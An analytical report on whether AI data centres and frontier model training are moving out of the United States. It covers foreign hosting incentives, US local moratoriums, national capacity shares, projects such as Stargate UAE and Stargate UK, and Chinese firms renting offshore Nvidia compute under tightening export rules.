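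The Gulf states also offer money. In 2024 G42 and the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala launched MGX, which Soliman describes as a $100 billion AI infrastructure investment firm. MGX and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund have invested in xAI. MGX has also put money into OpenAI's Stargate programme, so one host state, the UAE, has a financial interest in two rival developers. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund backs Humain, a state-owned company that is planning gigawatt-scale data centres.

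In return, Gulf governments want their own AI industries. Soliman explains that they expect oil to bring less revenue and influence in future, and hope AI will replace some of both. Shares in foreign AI companies let them see new technology and may lead to technology transfer. Humain has developed an Arabic language model, and Saudi Arabia is trying to build a chip design industry with dozens of firms. Both countries also need advanced chips, which they can get only with US approval. A 2025 US-Saudi agreement provided for Nvidia to supply Humain with 18,000 of them.

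India is offering a twenty-year tax holiday to foreign data centre operators that serve customers worldwide. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the holiday could save the owner of a 100 MW site more than half a billion dollars, roughly what a year's delay costs a US site. India is in effect giving up tax revenue to make up for slow construction. It gets construction, jobs and a place in the supply chain, but loses much of the tax that usually makes hosting worthwhile.

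The European offers rely more on speed. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden combine low taxes on electricity with fast permits and investment in the grid. They mostly sell power under long contracts and don't ask for shares in the companies they host. Britain promises cheaper electricity, faster planning decisions and grid connections up to five years sooner in its "AI Growth Zones". France has identified twelve sites that already have land permits, and four near power stations that could connect almost immediately. Both governments want computing capacity in their own countries. Australia states more clearly what it wants in return, giving priority to projects that serve its "national interests", for example by paying for renewable energy and sharing benefits with local communities.

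A host government also gains some control over the industry. It can tax the operator, require local partners and make companies keep certain data in the country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare this possible leverage to OPEC's, and think that even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI capacity would be enough to do real harm if a host could credibly take it offline.

Hosts can also make their terms less generous. Quebec's public utility has proposed charging large data centres about 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly double the rate for other large industrial customers. Ireland has ended its halt on new grid connections around Dublin, but new data centres must now have enough generators or batteries to cover their full demand. *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) reports construction bans in force in many parts of the world. A developer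 that leaves the United States to escape opposition may face opposition elsewhere after it has paid for the building.

### Opposition in the United States

Developers are finding it harder to get sites at home where they could build quickly, which would keep them from moving abroad. *Can California Pass A Data Center Moratorium?* (Lansing, 2026) cites a tracker that had recorded 28 local measures against data centres by December 2025 and nearly 600 a year later. The count includes moratoriums, which temporarily halt construction, and milder regulations. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide moratorium, which lasts a year, and almost a dozen other governors have signed orders restricting data centres or their tax breaks. Legislators in several states, including Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma, have proposed blocking new construction. But in June, state bills were struggling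 to pass while local campaigns were winning, according to *As data center worries grow, here is every US state* (Collins, 2026).

Texas matters most here because the Carnegie estimate of US building times assumes a state as welcoming to data centres as Texas has been. In August 2026 its governor, Greg Abbott, paused new grid connections for data centres. *Texas Used to Be ‘the Best Place’ to Build Data Centers* (Martin, 2026) reports that opposition also forces developers in Texas to seek the consent of local communities, which they had rarely needed before. The pause applies to grid connections, so sites that generate their own power may still be able to go ahead.

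In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, voters backed a ban or a pause in 38 of 41 local measures, according to an early count cited in *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?* (Kump, 2026). About three in four voters surveyed by the Associated Press opposed a new data centre in their community. In Sunbury, Ohio, where Amazon had proposed a $2 billion campus, 79 per cent voted to ban data centres above 25 MW. *The midterms didn’t stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it* (Gioino, 2026) notes that most of the bans, like Sunbury's, set a size limit. A town can still accept a small server building but not a gigawatt campus, so the bans mainly restrict the kind of site that frontier training needs.

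The local bans have so far delayed little data center capacity. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the total at 2.3 GW, equal to about 6 per cent of the 38 GW due to open in 2027, although the number of local measures has grown since. Opposition can also end a project without a ban. EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026) reports that local opposition accompanied at least $260 billion of cancelled investment in 2026. This does not show that opposition caused the cancellations, and developers often announce more than they intend to build. Most projects planned for 2027 are already under way, so the greater risk is to those planned for 2028 and later.

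Two days after the elections, OpenAI responded with promises to the places where it builds. In *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*, OpenAI says that host communities should have a clear say. It promises to pay the full cost of electricity and related infrastructure at future US campuses that it owns and operates, and to post financial guarantees before major spending begins so that other customers don't pay if it cancels a project. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026), OpenAI also promised to publish each site's water and electricity use and to largely stop asking public officials for nondisclosure agreements. The utility serving a planned campus in Georgia may cut the campus's supply by up to 1,000 MW when demand is high.

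OpenAI told Fortune that it had been preparing the commitments for months, so the election result was not the only cause. The commitments also exclude the data centres that OpenAI rents, which supply most of its computing. Even so, they suggest that the company would rather pay more to build at home than move abroad. The extra cost is probably modest, since an AI data centre spends only a small share of its revenue on electricity. OpenAI also wants similar rules for the whole industry, which would keep competitors from undercutting it by promising less.

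None of these accounts names a project that a developer built abroad after a US community turned it away, and Barnes only forecasts a turn to Latin America. Developers have usually looked for a friendlier state instead, often far from big cities. Phillips-Robins and colleagues credit much of America's speed to this freedom to choose, which they warn is under threat. It is too early to rule out moves abroad, however, because most of the bans date from 2026 and a large data centre takes about two years to open.

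### Should the home state match the offers?

In the game, the home state could persuade each developer to stay by paying it more than 4. Two such payments would cost a little over 8 and save the home state 12. But the host could raise its offer, and once each developer needed 6 to stay, the home state would be giving the developers everything it saved. In practice, a subsidy would also go to many companies that had never planned to leave. A shared rule would keep the developers at home without the expense.

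Phillips-Robins and colleagues oppose electricity subsidies, which they think are likely to be "money wasted". Data centres that can get connected will earn enough without public help, and a lower price does nothing for those that can't. They also criticise long tax holidays like India's, because AI may change the economy greatly within twenty years, and a government might by then depend on taxing the industry it had exempted. They find that tax rates matter more when data centres are more profitable, which implies that a tax holiday most benefits the most profitable owners, who have the least need for it.

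Phillips-Robins and colleagues would rather governments offered speed. Projects could move to the front of the queue if they used clean energy, paid for grid upgrades or agreed to cut their demand when power was short. Charging for a place in the queue would help too, since people in the industry told the Carnegie team that two-thirds of requests "vanish" when developers have to pay. Permits can also be quick, as when OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, got its initial permit for gas turbines within two weeks of applying. The team does accept some public spending, such as support for transformer factories where the market has failed, and financial incentives for fuel cells or solar power on site.

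The best argument for matching foreign offers is that a subsidy can change where a company builds even if the project would be profitable without it. The Carnegie estimate for India supports this, since a tax saving as large as the cost of a year's delay could plausibly change which of two countries a company chooses. The Carnegie model also leaves out what the home country loses when weights are less secure abroad, so it cannot show that paying to avoid that loss would be a waste. OpenAI, which would benefit, wants Congress to expand tax incentives for clean electricity and speed up work on transmission lines. But if faster permits can bring the same projects home, they would be much cheaper.

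Subsidies and faster approvals both depend on local consent. More than 70 per cent of Americans in a poll cited by Gioino would oppose a data centre near them, most often because of rising electricity prices, and a subsidy would make the same people pay through their taxes as well. In Perry, Ohio, 87 per cent of voters backed requiring large developers that want tax breaks to post financial guarantees and meet noise limits. Faster approvals could also cause resentment if they leave residents less time to object. Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that governments need public support to build quickly, because lawsuits and local opposition can delay a project for years.

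## How much AI development has moved abroad so far

The United States has received 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing capacity since 2022, and China about 10 per cent, according to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The other 18 per cent or so has gone to the rest of the world. Even if US developers used every AI chip outside China, only a fifth of their computing would be abroad. The real share is probably lower, because local companies and governments use many of the chips in Europe, Asia and the Gulf.

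### Three ways of counting

Epoch AI used customs records of hardware entering each country and added domestic production, which matters mainly for China. Customs officers record where a shipment goes, but not who will use it or whether anyone ever switches it on. They also miss smuggled goods. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had taken the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. That is about a third of China's computing capacity but only 3 per cent of the world's, so an error of that size could change the US share by at most about three percentage points.

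Customs records can also be wrong about what a shipment contains. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) compares US records of imports from Taiwan with Taiwan's records of the same trade, under three tariff codes covering AI servers and their parts. In the first seven months of 2025, Taiwan recorded nearly four times as much as the United States under one of the codes, but the two countries' totals for all three codes differed by less than 4 per cent. Trade records therefore seem to be more reliable about where hardware went than about what kind of hardware it was.

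Another way is to count clusters, which are large groups of AI chips that work together as one machine. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which Konstantin Pilz worked on along with RAND's forecast, found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance in its dataset and China had 15 per cent. The dataset draws on public reports of about 500 clusters, which hold an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity. It is better evidence about training than about inference, because a training cluster with 100,000 chips attracts much more attention than inference servers scattered across ordinary cloud buildings.

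Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, counted data centres instead of chips. They compiled an inventory of 9,946 from company announcements, planning documents and other public sources, and found direct evidence of AI hardware or AI work at 181. They then trained a statistical model to recognise features these sites shared, such as high power capacity, densely packed racks and liquid cooling, and used it to find similar ones. This gave 391 AI-oriented facilities, including planned ones, with borderline cases counted only in part. In 2024 the United States had 9.2 of the 13.8 GW at these sites, or 67 per cent.

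This method misses sites that nobody has described publicly, and the gap is probably largest in China. Xie and colleagues expect China to have only 2.5 GW of AI capacity in 2030. But if AI chips worldwide needed about 30 GW at the end of 2025, as Epoch estimates, a 10 per cent share would mean China already had around 3 GW that year. Missing Chinese sites make the US share look too high. The study also measures power rather than computing. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so this understates the share of any country whose chips are newer than average.

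The three results lie between 67 and 75 per cent, even though the methods have different weaknesses. But all three methods measure where the hardware is, not how much of US developers' work happens there.

### The US share over time

If US developers were moving a large part of their work abroad, the US share of capacity should be falling. The best data on this comes from the Federal Reserve, which added up the clusters in Epoch's dataset by region for each month from January 2020 to July 2025. The table shows the US share of the total with and without China. The share without China is the better test, because US developers are very unlikely to relocate to China and the Chinese figures are only lower bounds.

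| Month | US share of all listed capacity | US share without China |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | 40% | 67% |
| December 2022 | 49% | 69% |
| December 2023 | 66% | 77% |
| July 2024 | 48% | 67% |
| December 2024 | 62% | 81% |
| July 2025 | 69% | 83% |

The US share rose overall but dropped sharply in the first half of 2024. Between December 2023 and July 2024, listed capacity nearly tripled outside the United States, China and the European Union, while US capacity grew by about half. Aschenbrenner's essays appeared in June 2024, near the low point, when a shift abroad would have looked more plausible than it does now. By December, the US share excluding China had more than recovered, and the US share of all listed capacity had recovered most of its loss.

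A single large cluster can noticeably change these figures. US capacity jumped by almost a quarter in July 2025, which raised the US share excluding China from 80 to 83 per cent. The trend over several years is more reliable than any one month, and trade data show the same trend. The US share of the world's AI-related imports rose from 29 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in the first seven months of 2025. These import figures include some ordinary computer equipment and goods that the importing country later re-exported.

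Data on running clusters would be slow to show relocation, because a large site takes about two years to build. Epoch's 72 per cent figure is more recent, but it covers everything since 2022, so it could mask a fall in the latest year, though not a very large one. If deliveries doubled every year, the latest year would account for about half of the total, so a drop from 75 to 60 per cent in that year would have lowered the overall figure to about 67 per cent.

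According to the Federal Reserve, the US share of existing and planned capacity outside China is 87 per cent for the end of 2026, 85 per cent for the end of 2027 and 54 per cent for 2030. More than half of the capacity due after 2027 would be outside the United States. These plans are the strongest statistical support for the idea that AI development will move abroad.

But these figures date from mid-2025 and mostly count announced projects at their full capacity. The Federal Reserve also assigned some projects without a completion date to 2030. Xie and colleagues, who reduced each project's capacity according to how far along it was, expect the US share to rise to 73 per cent by 2030, or 35.3 of 48.5 GW. Their method greatly lowers the figure for the UAE. A 5 GW campus there would exceed the AI capacity they expect in any country except the United States, but they expect the UAE to have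 less than Britain's 1.4 GW.

Even on the estimate by Xie and colleagues, AI capacity outside the United States would nearly triple, from 4.6 GW in 2024 to 13.2 GW in 2030. Electricity use by AI data centres would grow about eightfold in Malaysia and nearly tenfold in India. The US total would grow faster than the foreign total, and Texas alone would have 12.1 GW, almost as much as all foreign countries combined. Just over half of the growth in Texas would run on power generated on site. Xie and colleagues expect on-site generation to supply 20 per cent of the electricity for US AI data centres by 2030, which suggests that many developers who cannot get a grid connection are still building in the United States.

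### Foreign projects from announcement to running chips

The history of individual projects can show whether a particular developer has moved, which national shares cannot. The table gives the last stage each project is known to have reached, with a date, because some have been public for more than a year with little reported progress.

| Project | Plan | Latest known stage | Announced purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
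| Stargate UAE (OpenAI, G42) | 1 GW, with 200 MW in 2026 | Two buildings finished and in testing, December 2026; OpenAI had not signed a lease in September | AI services for the UAE and the surrounding region |
| Stargate UK (OpenAI, Nscale) | 8,000 chips, possibly 31,000 | Paused, April 2026 | Running models under British jurisdiction |
| Stargate Norway (OpenAI, Nscale, Aker) | 230 MW and 100,000 chips by the end of 2026 | Microsoft contract for computing at the same campus, September 2025 | AI services for Norway and northern Europe |
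| Microsoft with G42 | 200 MW of additional capacity in the UAE | Chips running at Microsoft's existing sites, November 2025 | Access to models from several developers |
| xAI with Humain | 500 MW in Saudi Arabia | Announcement, November 2025 | Includes use of xAI's Grok across the country |
| Amazon with Humain | Up to 150,000 chips in Riyadh | Announcement, November 2025 | Cloud and AI services |

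#### Stargate UAE

Presidents Donald Trump and Mohamed bin Zayed attended the unveiling of the Abu Dhabi campus in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 1 GW data centre within a planned 5 GW campus, with G42 leading a group of US partners. A week later, in *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI named the 1 GW project Stargate UAE and promised the first 200 MW in 2026.

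Eighteen months later the site still had no running capacity. In *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry updated on 18 November 2026, Epoch AI expected the first 200 MW at the beginning of December and the full 1 GW in January 2028. Epoch's most recent satellite photograph, from November 2025, showed two partly built halls. To estimate when they would open, Epoch compared them with a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, which was more than a year behind schedule.

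Epoch's estimate for the first phase was nearly right. On 8 December, Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that Khazna, a G42 company, had finished both buildings and was starting to test their equipment before normal use. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) adds that Khazna was about to deliver the 100 MW site in Ajman. The Abu Dhabi buildings took about 18 months from the first land clearing, which is fast even for the UAE.

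It is much less certain that OpenAI will use the buildings in Abu Dhabi. Officials had presented OpenAI as the first tenant of the 5 GW campus, eventually taking 20 per cent of it. But in September 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI still had not signed a lease and that the deal "now appears to be stalled". MSN also carried the article, as *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). OpenAI did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. The deal could still go ahead, but finished buildings are not evidence that OpenAI has moved any work to Abu Dhabi.

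OpenAI has since signed a series of agreements in Abu Dhabi, and in November funds in the region were discussing a part in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Lee's *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (2026). The agreements cover energy, investment and government use of AI, so they may not settle who will rent the data centre. The campus may also change, since the UAE is revising its plans after the war with Iran, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

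Export licences could slow the project after the first phase. Epoch writes that reported agreements seem to let G42 or Oracle, another partner, buy 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The first 200 MW would hold the equivalent of 253,000 H100s, and the full site the equivalent of 2.02 million. If each chip does the work of 2.5 H100s, the first phase would use about one year's allowance. If later chips were twice as powerful, the remaining 800 MW would still need about 350,000, or three and a half years' allowance. Meeting Epoch's date of January 2028 therefore seems to require either a larger allowance or much faster improvement in chips.

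#### Stargate UK

OpenAI announced Stargate UK in September 2025, during a state visit by Trump. The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) describes a plan for 8,000 chips in north-east England, which OpenAI and its partners, Nvidia and the London data centre company Nscale, could expand to 31,000. The commitment was never firm, as Verdict reported only that OpenAI had "explored" leasing up to 8,000 chips from Nscale in early 2026.

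In April 2026 OpenAI paused its Stargate UK data center project. It said it would go ahead when "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" made a long-term investment possible, in a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). According to The Next Web, the regulatory complaint was about copyright rules for AI. OpenAI did not give a date for resuming work.

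Energy was probably not the main reason for pausing a project of this size. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 8,000 chips draw about 16 MW. A year's electricity would cost around $10.5 million at the US price of 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, and $31.5 million at three times that price, which is roughly the level in Britain. The extra $21 million a year is small for a company that was planning a global network of data centres. Expanding to 31,000 chips would raise the extra cost to about $80 million a year, which might matter more.

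Press reports suggest other reasons. Bloomberg wrote that OpenAI was cutting back its ambitious spending plans before going public. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Stargate Pause Puts 5,000 UK Jobs, AI Growth Plans at Risk* reports that the company had closed its video app Sora only weeks earlier, and that the British government had not tested any of OpenAI's technology despite signing a memorandum with the company in July 2025. Weak demand from the government would have been a serious problem for a project meant to serve it.

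Preparations also seem to have been limited. The Guardian found that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site before announcing the project (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*). An earlier investigation had found a scaffolding yard on the planned site of a supercomputer. Stargate UK is therefore weak evidence for either side of the argument about relocation. High energy costs may have helped keep a small project out of Britain, but no work had moved there.

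#### Norway, Microsoft and Saudi Arabia

In July 2025 OpenAI, Nscale and the Norwegian industrial company Aker announced Stargate Norway, a 230 MW campus near Narvik that was planned to run on hydroelectric power and have 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. OpenAI was to be one of the first customers. Two months later, Microsoft signed a five-year contract, worth about $6.2 billion, to rent computing at the campus. Adding up headlines would exaggerate how much US companies are building abroad, because the same campus can be counted once for OpenAI's announcement and again for Microsoft's contract.

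Microsoft also had chips running in the UAE well before Stargate UAE was ready. In November 2025 its president, Brad Smith, said that Microsoft had the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, an older chip, in the country and licences for the equivalent of another 60,400. Microsoft was using its chips there to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, as well as its own, so a US company was clearly serving frontier models from the Gulf. But 21,500 A100s do about the same work as 7,000 H100s, which is small compared with the 1.2 million or so that Anthropic alone was using.

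In Saudi Arabia, Humain has made deals with xAI and Amazon. The 500 MW data centre for xAI would be large enough for frontier training, but the companies announced it alongside a plan to make Grok, xAI's chatbot, available throughout the country. Amazon's project in Riyadh is for a cloud business that rents computing to many customers. In the same month, the US government authorised Humain to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. At 2 kW each, the chips would need about 70 MW, compared with 500 MW for the xAI site alone.

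### Frontier training abroad

No account of these projects describes a frontier model that a US developer trained abroad. The best-known training sites are in the United States. OpenAI trained GPT-4 at Microsoft's data centres in Iowa, and xAI trained Grok 3 in Memphis. Foreign training is therefore probably uncommon, but an isolated case might not be public.

Developers rarely disclose where they train a model. Google has said that it trained the first Gemini Ultra across several data centres but did not name them, so outsiders cannot tell whether all of them were in the United States. They would have the same difficulty with a model trained mostly at home and partly abroad.

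Rented computing is also hard to trace. Epoch AI's chip data cover ownership, not use, so they cannot show where a developer that rents chips trains its models. A cloud company could rent a foreign cluster to a US developer for three months without changing the cluster's ownership, its customs records or how the building looks. Satellite photographs can show how much cooling equipment a site has, but not what its chips are used for.

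Some foreign sites already have, or will soon have, enough chips for a frontier run. An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second at the precision usual in training, and developers typically get about 40 per cent of that in practice. The time needed for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations on N such chips is therefore

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (N × 0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup>) seconds.

The first phase of Stargate UAE, equivalent to 253,000 H100s, could finish the run in about 11 days. The 8,000 chips in the original plan for Stargate UK, each equivalent to 2.5 H100s, would take nearly five months, and 31,000 of them would take just over five weeks. Microsoft's capacity in the UAE in late 2025 would have taken about 14 months, which is much too long to be practical. These figures assume that fast connections link all the chips at a site, which training requires and inference often does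 not. They also cover only the final run, and the largest models of the next few years will probably need much more computing.

A site's stated purpose does not limit what its operator can do with it later. A data centre built to answer users' questions could switch to training if its chips were well enough connected and customer demand was low, and one built for training could also serve users. OpenAI's announcement describes Stargate as a plan for "frontier-scale compute capacity around the world", which could cover either use.

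Smaller parts of AI development would be even harder to detect. A developer might rent a few thousand chips abroad to run inference for research or to adapt a finished model for a particular customer, and neither would require a new campus or a public announcement. If relocation has begun at all, it could have begun with such work, which can put valuable weights at risk without noticeably changing each country's share of computing capacity.

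### Relocation or local demand

Most of the evidence about why companies build abroad suggests ordinary expansion. In the UAE, OpenAI promised nationwide access to ChatGPT and help with government, health care and education. It also expected the site to reach people within 2,000 miles, up to half of the world's population. That distance is well within the limit given by Qu and colleagues, though the limit matters only for inference, not for training.

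Demand in Britain was supposed to come from customers who need their data to stay in the country. Tech and Business' *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK data center plan* describes a site where the government could run advanced models locally, which OpenAI had said would be useful "for specialist use cases where jurisdiction matters". A data centre in Virginia could not serve these customers, however cheap its electricity, so building one in Britain would not move work out of the United States.

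Stargate UAE's full size of 1 GW is harder to explain by local demand alone. OpenAI put its total computing capacity in 2025 at about 1.9 GW and used roughly half of it to serve users. The full site would therefore have about as much capacity as OpenAI used that year to serve the whole world, far more than the UAE's population of about 11 million could need. The extra capacity may be for exports. In October 2026 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, described AI services as a potential export business for the country and linked this to the campus, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. The campus is close enough to serve India, Pakistan and much of the Middle East. The extra capacity could also be for training, which no public document rules out.

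Serving foreign users from abroad can also be relocation if a US site used to serve them. Suppose a developer serves users in Dubai from a data centre in Virginia, then moves this work to Abu Dhabi. The chips in Virginia become available for training, so the developer has got around a power shortage at home by moving only inference. A company short of power would probably move this kind of work first, since inference is easier to place abroad than training.

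A shift like this would be hard to distinguish from new demand. A developer whose foreign users double in number might build abroad for the new ones and keep serving the old ones from home, and the new site would look the same as one that took over existing work from home. The rising US share of capacity shows that such moves have been small compared with construction at home. OpenAI's plans have similar proportions, with more than 9 GW at US Stargate sites by 2029 and 1 GW in the UAE. The UAE also agreed to invest in US Stargate sites as part of the same deal, which was meant to add capacity in both countries.

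A US developer's plan to build in Narvik, Norway, may be the best example of cheap power influencing the choice of site. Norway has fewer than six million people, and the project's announcement offered spare capacity to customers in Britain, the other Nordic countries and the rest of northern Europe. Hydroelectric power made Narvik more attractive than London or Frankfurt, but the main alternative was probably another European site rather than one in Texas. Cheap electricity can therefore determine which foreign country gets a data centre even when a power shortage in the United States played no part in the decision to build abroad.

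## Chinese developers that train in foreign data centres

Some of China's largest technology companies train models abroad, while no public account describes a US developer training a frontier model abroad. In *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, a Financial Times report carried by the Irish Times in November 2025, two people with direct knowledge said that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies training their latest language models in Southeast Asia. This counts as relocation because the companies would otherwise have trained these models in China, and it is the best-documented case. The companies also use data centres in the region to serve customers outside China, which is ordinary expansion.

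### A shortage of chips

China has plenty of power and data centre buildings. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 1,000 Chinese data centres with over 24 GW of capacity, more than in Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined. They estimate that 100 MW takes 12 months to build in China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated 24 months for a US site, although the two estimates may not measure exactly the same period. Everlyn and colleagues note that published figures for China's capacity differ by a factor of 15, but China has little reason to send training abroad for electricity when it can build this fast.

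Advanced chips are much scarcer. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and US export controls keep most of them out of China.

The timing also suggests that chips were the reason. Training abroad increased steadily after April 2025, when the US government moved to restrict sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek, which had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the bans, kept training in China. It had the same electricity as its competitors but did not need to go abroad for chips. The Irish Times also reports that Chinese companies increasingly use domestic chips for inference and prefer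 Nvidia's for training. Chinese developers short of the best chips have moved training abroad, while a US developer short of power would probably move inference first.

Chinese developers, especially start-ups, are also short of capital, as Kyle Chan told a US congressional committee in April 2026. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. This may explain why a company rents chips instead of buying them, but it does not explain why the company rents them in Malaysia.

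### Hard drives to Malaysia

In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips for training a model. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, a Wall Street Journal report (Huang and Lin, 2025), describes how the engineers loaded the data onto about 300 servers with Nvidia chips, which their employer had rented at a Malaysian data centre. The engineers later returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's weights.

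The engineers had spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and adjusting the training program, because large changes would be hard to make once the data had left China. They flew because sending so much data over the internet could take months. At 100 megabits per second, for example, 80 terabytes would take 74 days, while 400 gigabytes of results would take about nine hours. The finished weights were therefore far easier to move than the training data.

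The company also took care not to attract attention. It had used the same data centre in July 2024 through a subsidiary in Singapore. Nvidia and its vendors then tightened their checks on who was using their chips, and the data centre asked the company to work through a Malaysian entity instead. The company registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. The year before, the engineers had carried the drives in one piece of luggage, but this time they split them between four suitcases to avoid suspicion at Malaysian customs.

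This was probably not a frontier training run. If each server held eight chips as fast as an H100, the company had rented about 2,400 chips. On the assumptions used earlier for Stargate UAE, they would need more than three years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. The Financial Times report is therefore better evidence that leading Chinese models are trained in foreign data centres, although the Malaysian case shows in much more detail how a company can train abroad.

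Malaysia's trade ministry said that it was checking the report of this arrangement, but that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law and data centres could make their own commercial decisions. Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) adds that the ministry promised to act against companies that evaded export controls and to help other governments monitor trade in sensitive goods.

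### Who holds what

A company from outside China usually owns and operates the data centre. A Chinese developer can't easily buy the chips itself, even through a foreign subsidiary. Since November 2023, US rules have required a licence to export advanced chips to companies headquartered in China. CM Trade Law (2026), a legal blog, reports that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement also covers their foreign subsidiaries.

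The Chinese developer then leases the computing, either directly or through a local entity. US law long allowed this. In 2009 BIS advised that its export rules did not cover computing power provided through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the "diffusion rule", which would have restricted such leases. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, though it warned US companies to stop customers from using their chips to train Chinese models. Huang and Lin write that the layers of intermediaries between Nvidia and the final user make it hard to tell whether anyone is breaking US rules. In Johor, Malaysia, for example, a company called Speedmatrix reportedly ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data centre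 owned by a third company, YTL.

Chinese rules bar technology companies from taking private data out of the country, so a developer that adapts a model to a Chinese client's records has to finish training it in China.

During training, the foreign company's data centre holds a complete copy of the model. Afterwards, the developer takes the weights home and leaves the chips there. US export controls could keep the chips out of China, but they did not stop models trained on those chips from going there. Developers also need to erase the copies they leave behind, but Huang and Lin do not report whether the engineers in Malaysia did so.

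### How much capacity Chinese companies rent

The Institute for Progress estimated in October 2026 that remote access to foreign data centres provides about 24 per cent of the computing available to Chinese AI companies, and smuggled chips another 22 per cent. Jeong (2026), in the Korean news article *46% of China's AI computing relies on Nvidia chips*, puts the rented capacity at about 1 million of 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. That rented capacity is a little less than Anthropic alone was using a year earlier. If the trend had continued without new rules, it would have reached 2.8 million by the end of 2027, nearly a third of the total.

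ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reached a lower total of about 2.7 million H100-equivalents by adding up chip shipments, domestic production, reports of smuggling and estimated cloud access. Domestic chips and cloud access made up most of that total. A day later, a second ChinaTalk analysis estimated how much computing China's AI companies need and got 2.8 million. This agreement is weak confirmation, since the second analysis relied on more guesswork and its author already knew the first result. The Institute for Progress figure may be higher partly because it is for the end of 2026 and capacity is growing quickly.

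Nscale, OpenAI's partner in Stargate UK and Stargate Norway, has about $3 billion in leasing deals with Chinese companies, including ByteDance and Tencent, according to a Financial Times report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). Tencent is to use 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia. If each does the work of 2.5 H100s, the 6,000 chips could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in a little over six months. The totals for rented capacity include inference as well as training, so the training that has moved out of China uses less than 1 million H100-equivalents.

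### The November 2026 rule

The US government began to examine these rentals more closely after the Chinese developer Moonshot released its model Kimi K3. In August, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that BIS was mapping how Chinese companies legally rented chips abroad. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that by early November Nvidia was requiring its partners to keep at least 51 per cent of their capacity for customers from outside China. *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes how Chinese companies then tried to rent more capacity before any new restrictions arrived.

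A new rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the licence requirement applies worldwide. It also covers chips already abroad if they change hands or their use changes.

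"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. That many chips would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Data centres count together if they are networked to work as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a training cluster between two buildings. A Chinese developer could still rent smaller amounts of computing power at unconnected sites, which would be useful for inference but of little use for a single large training run.

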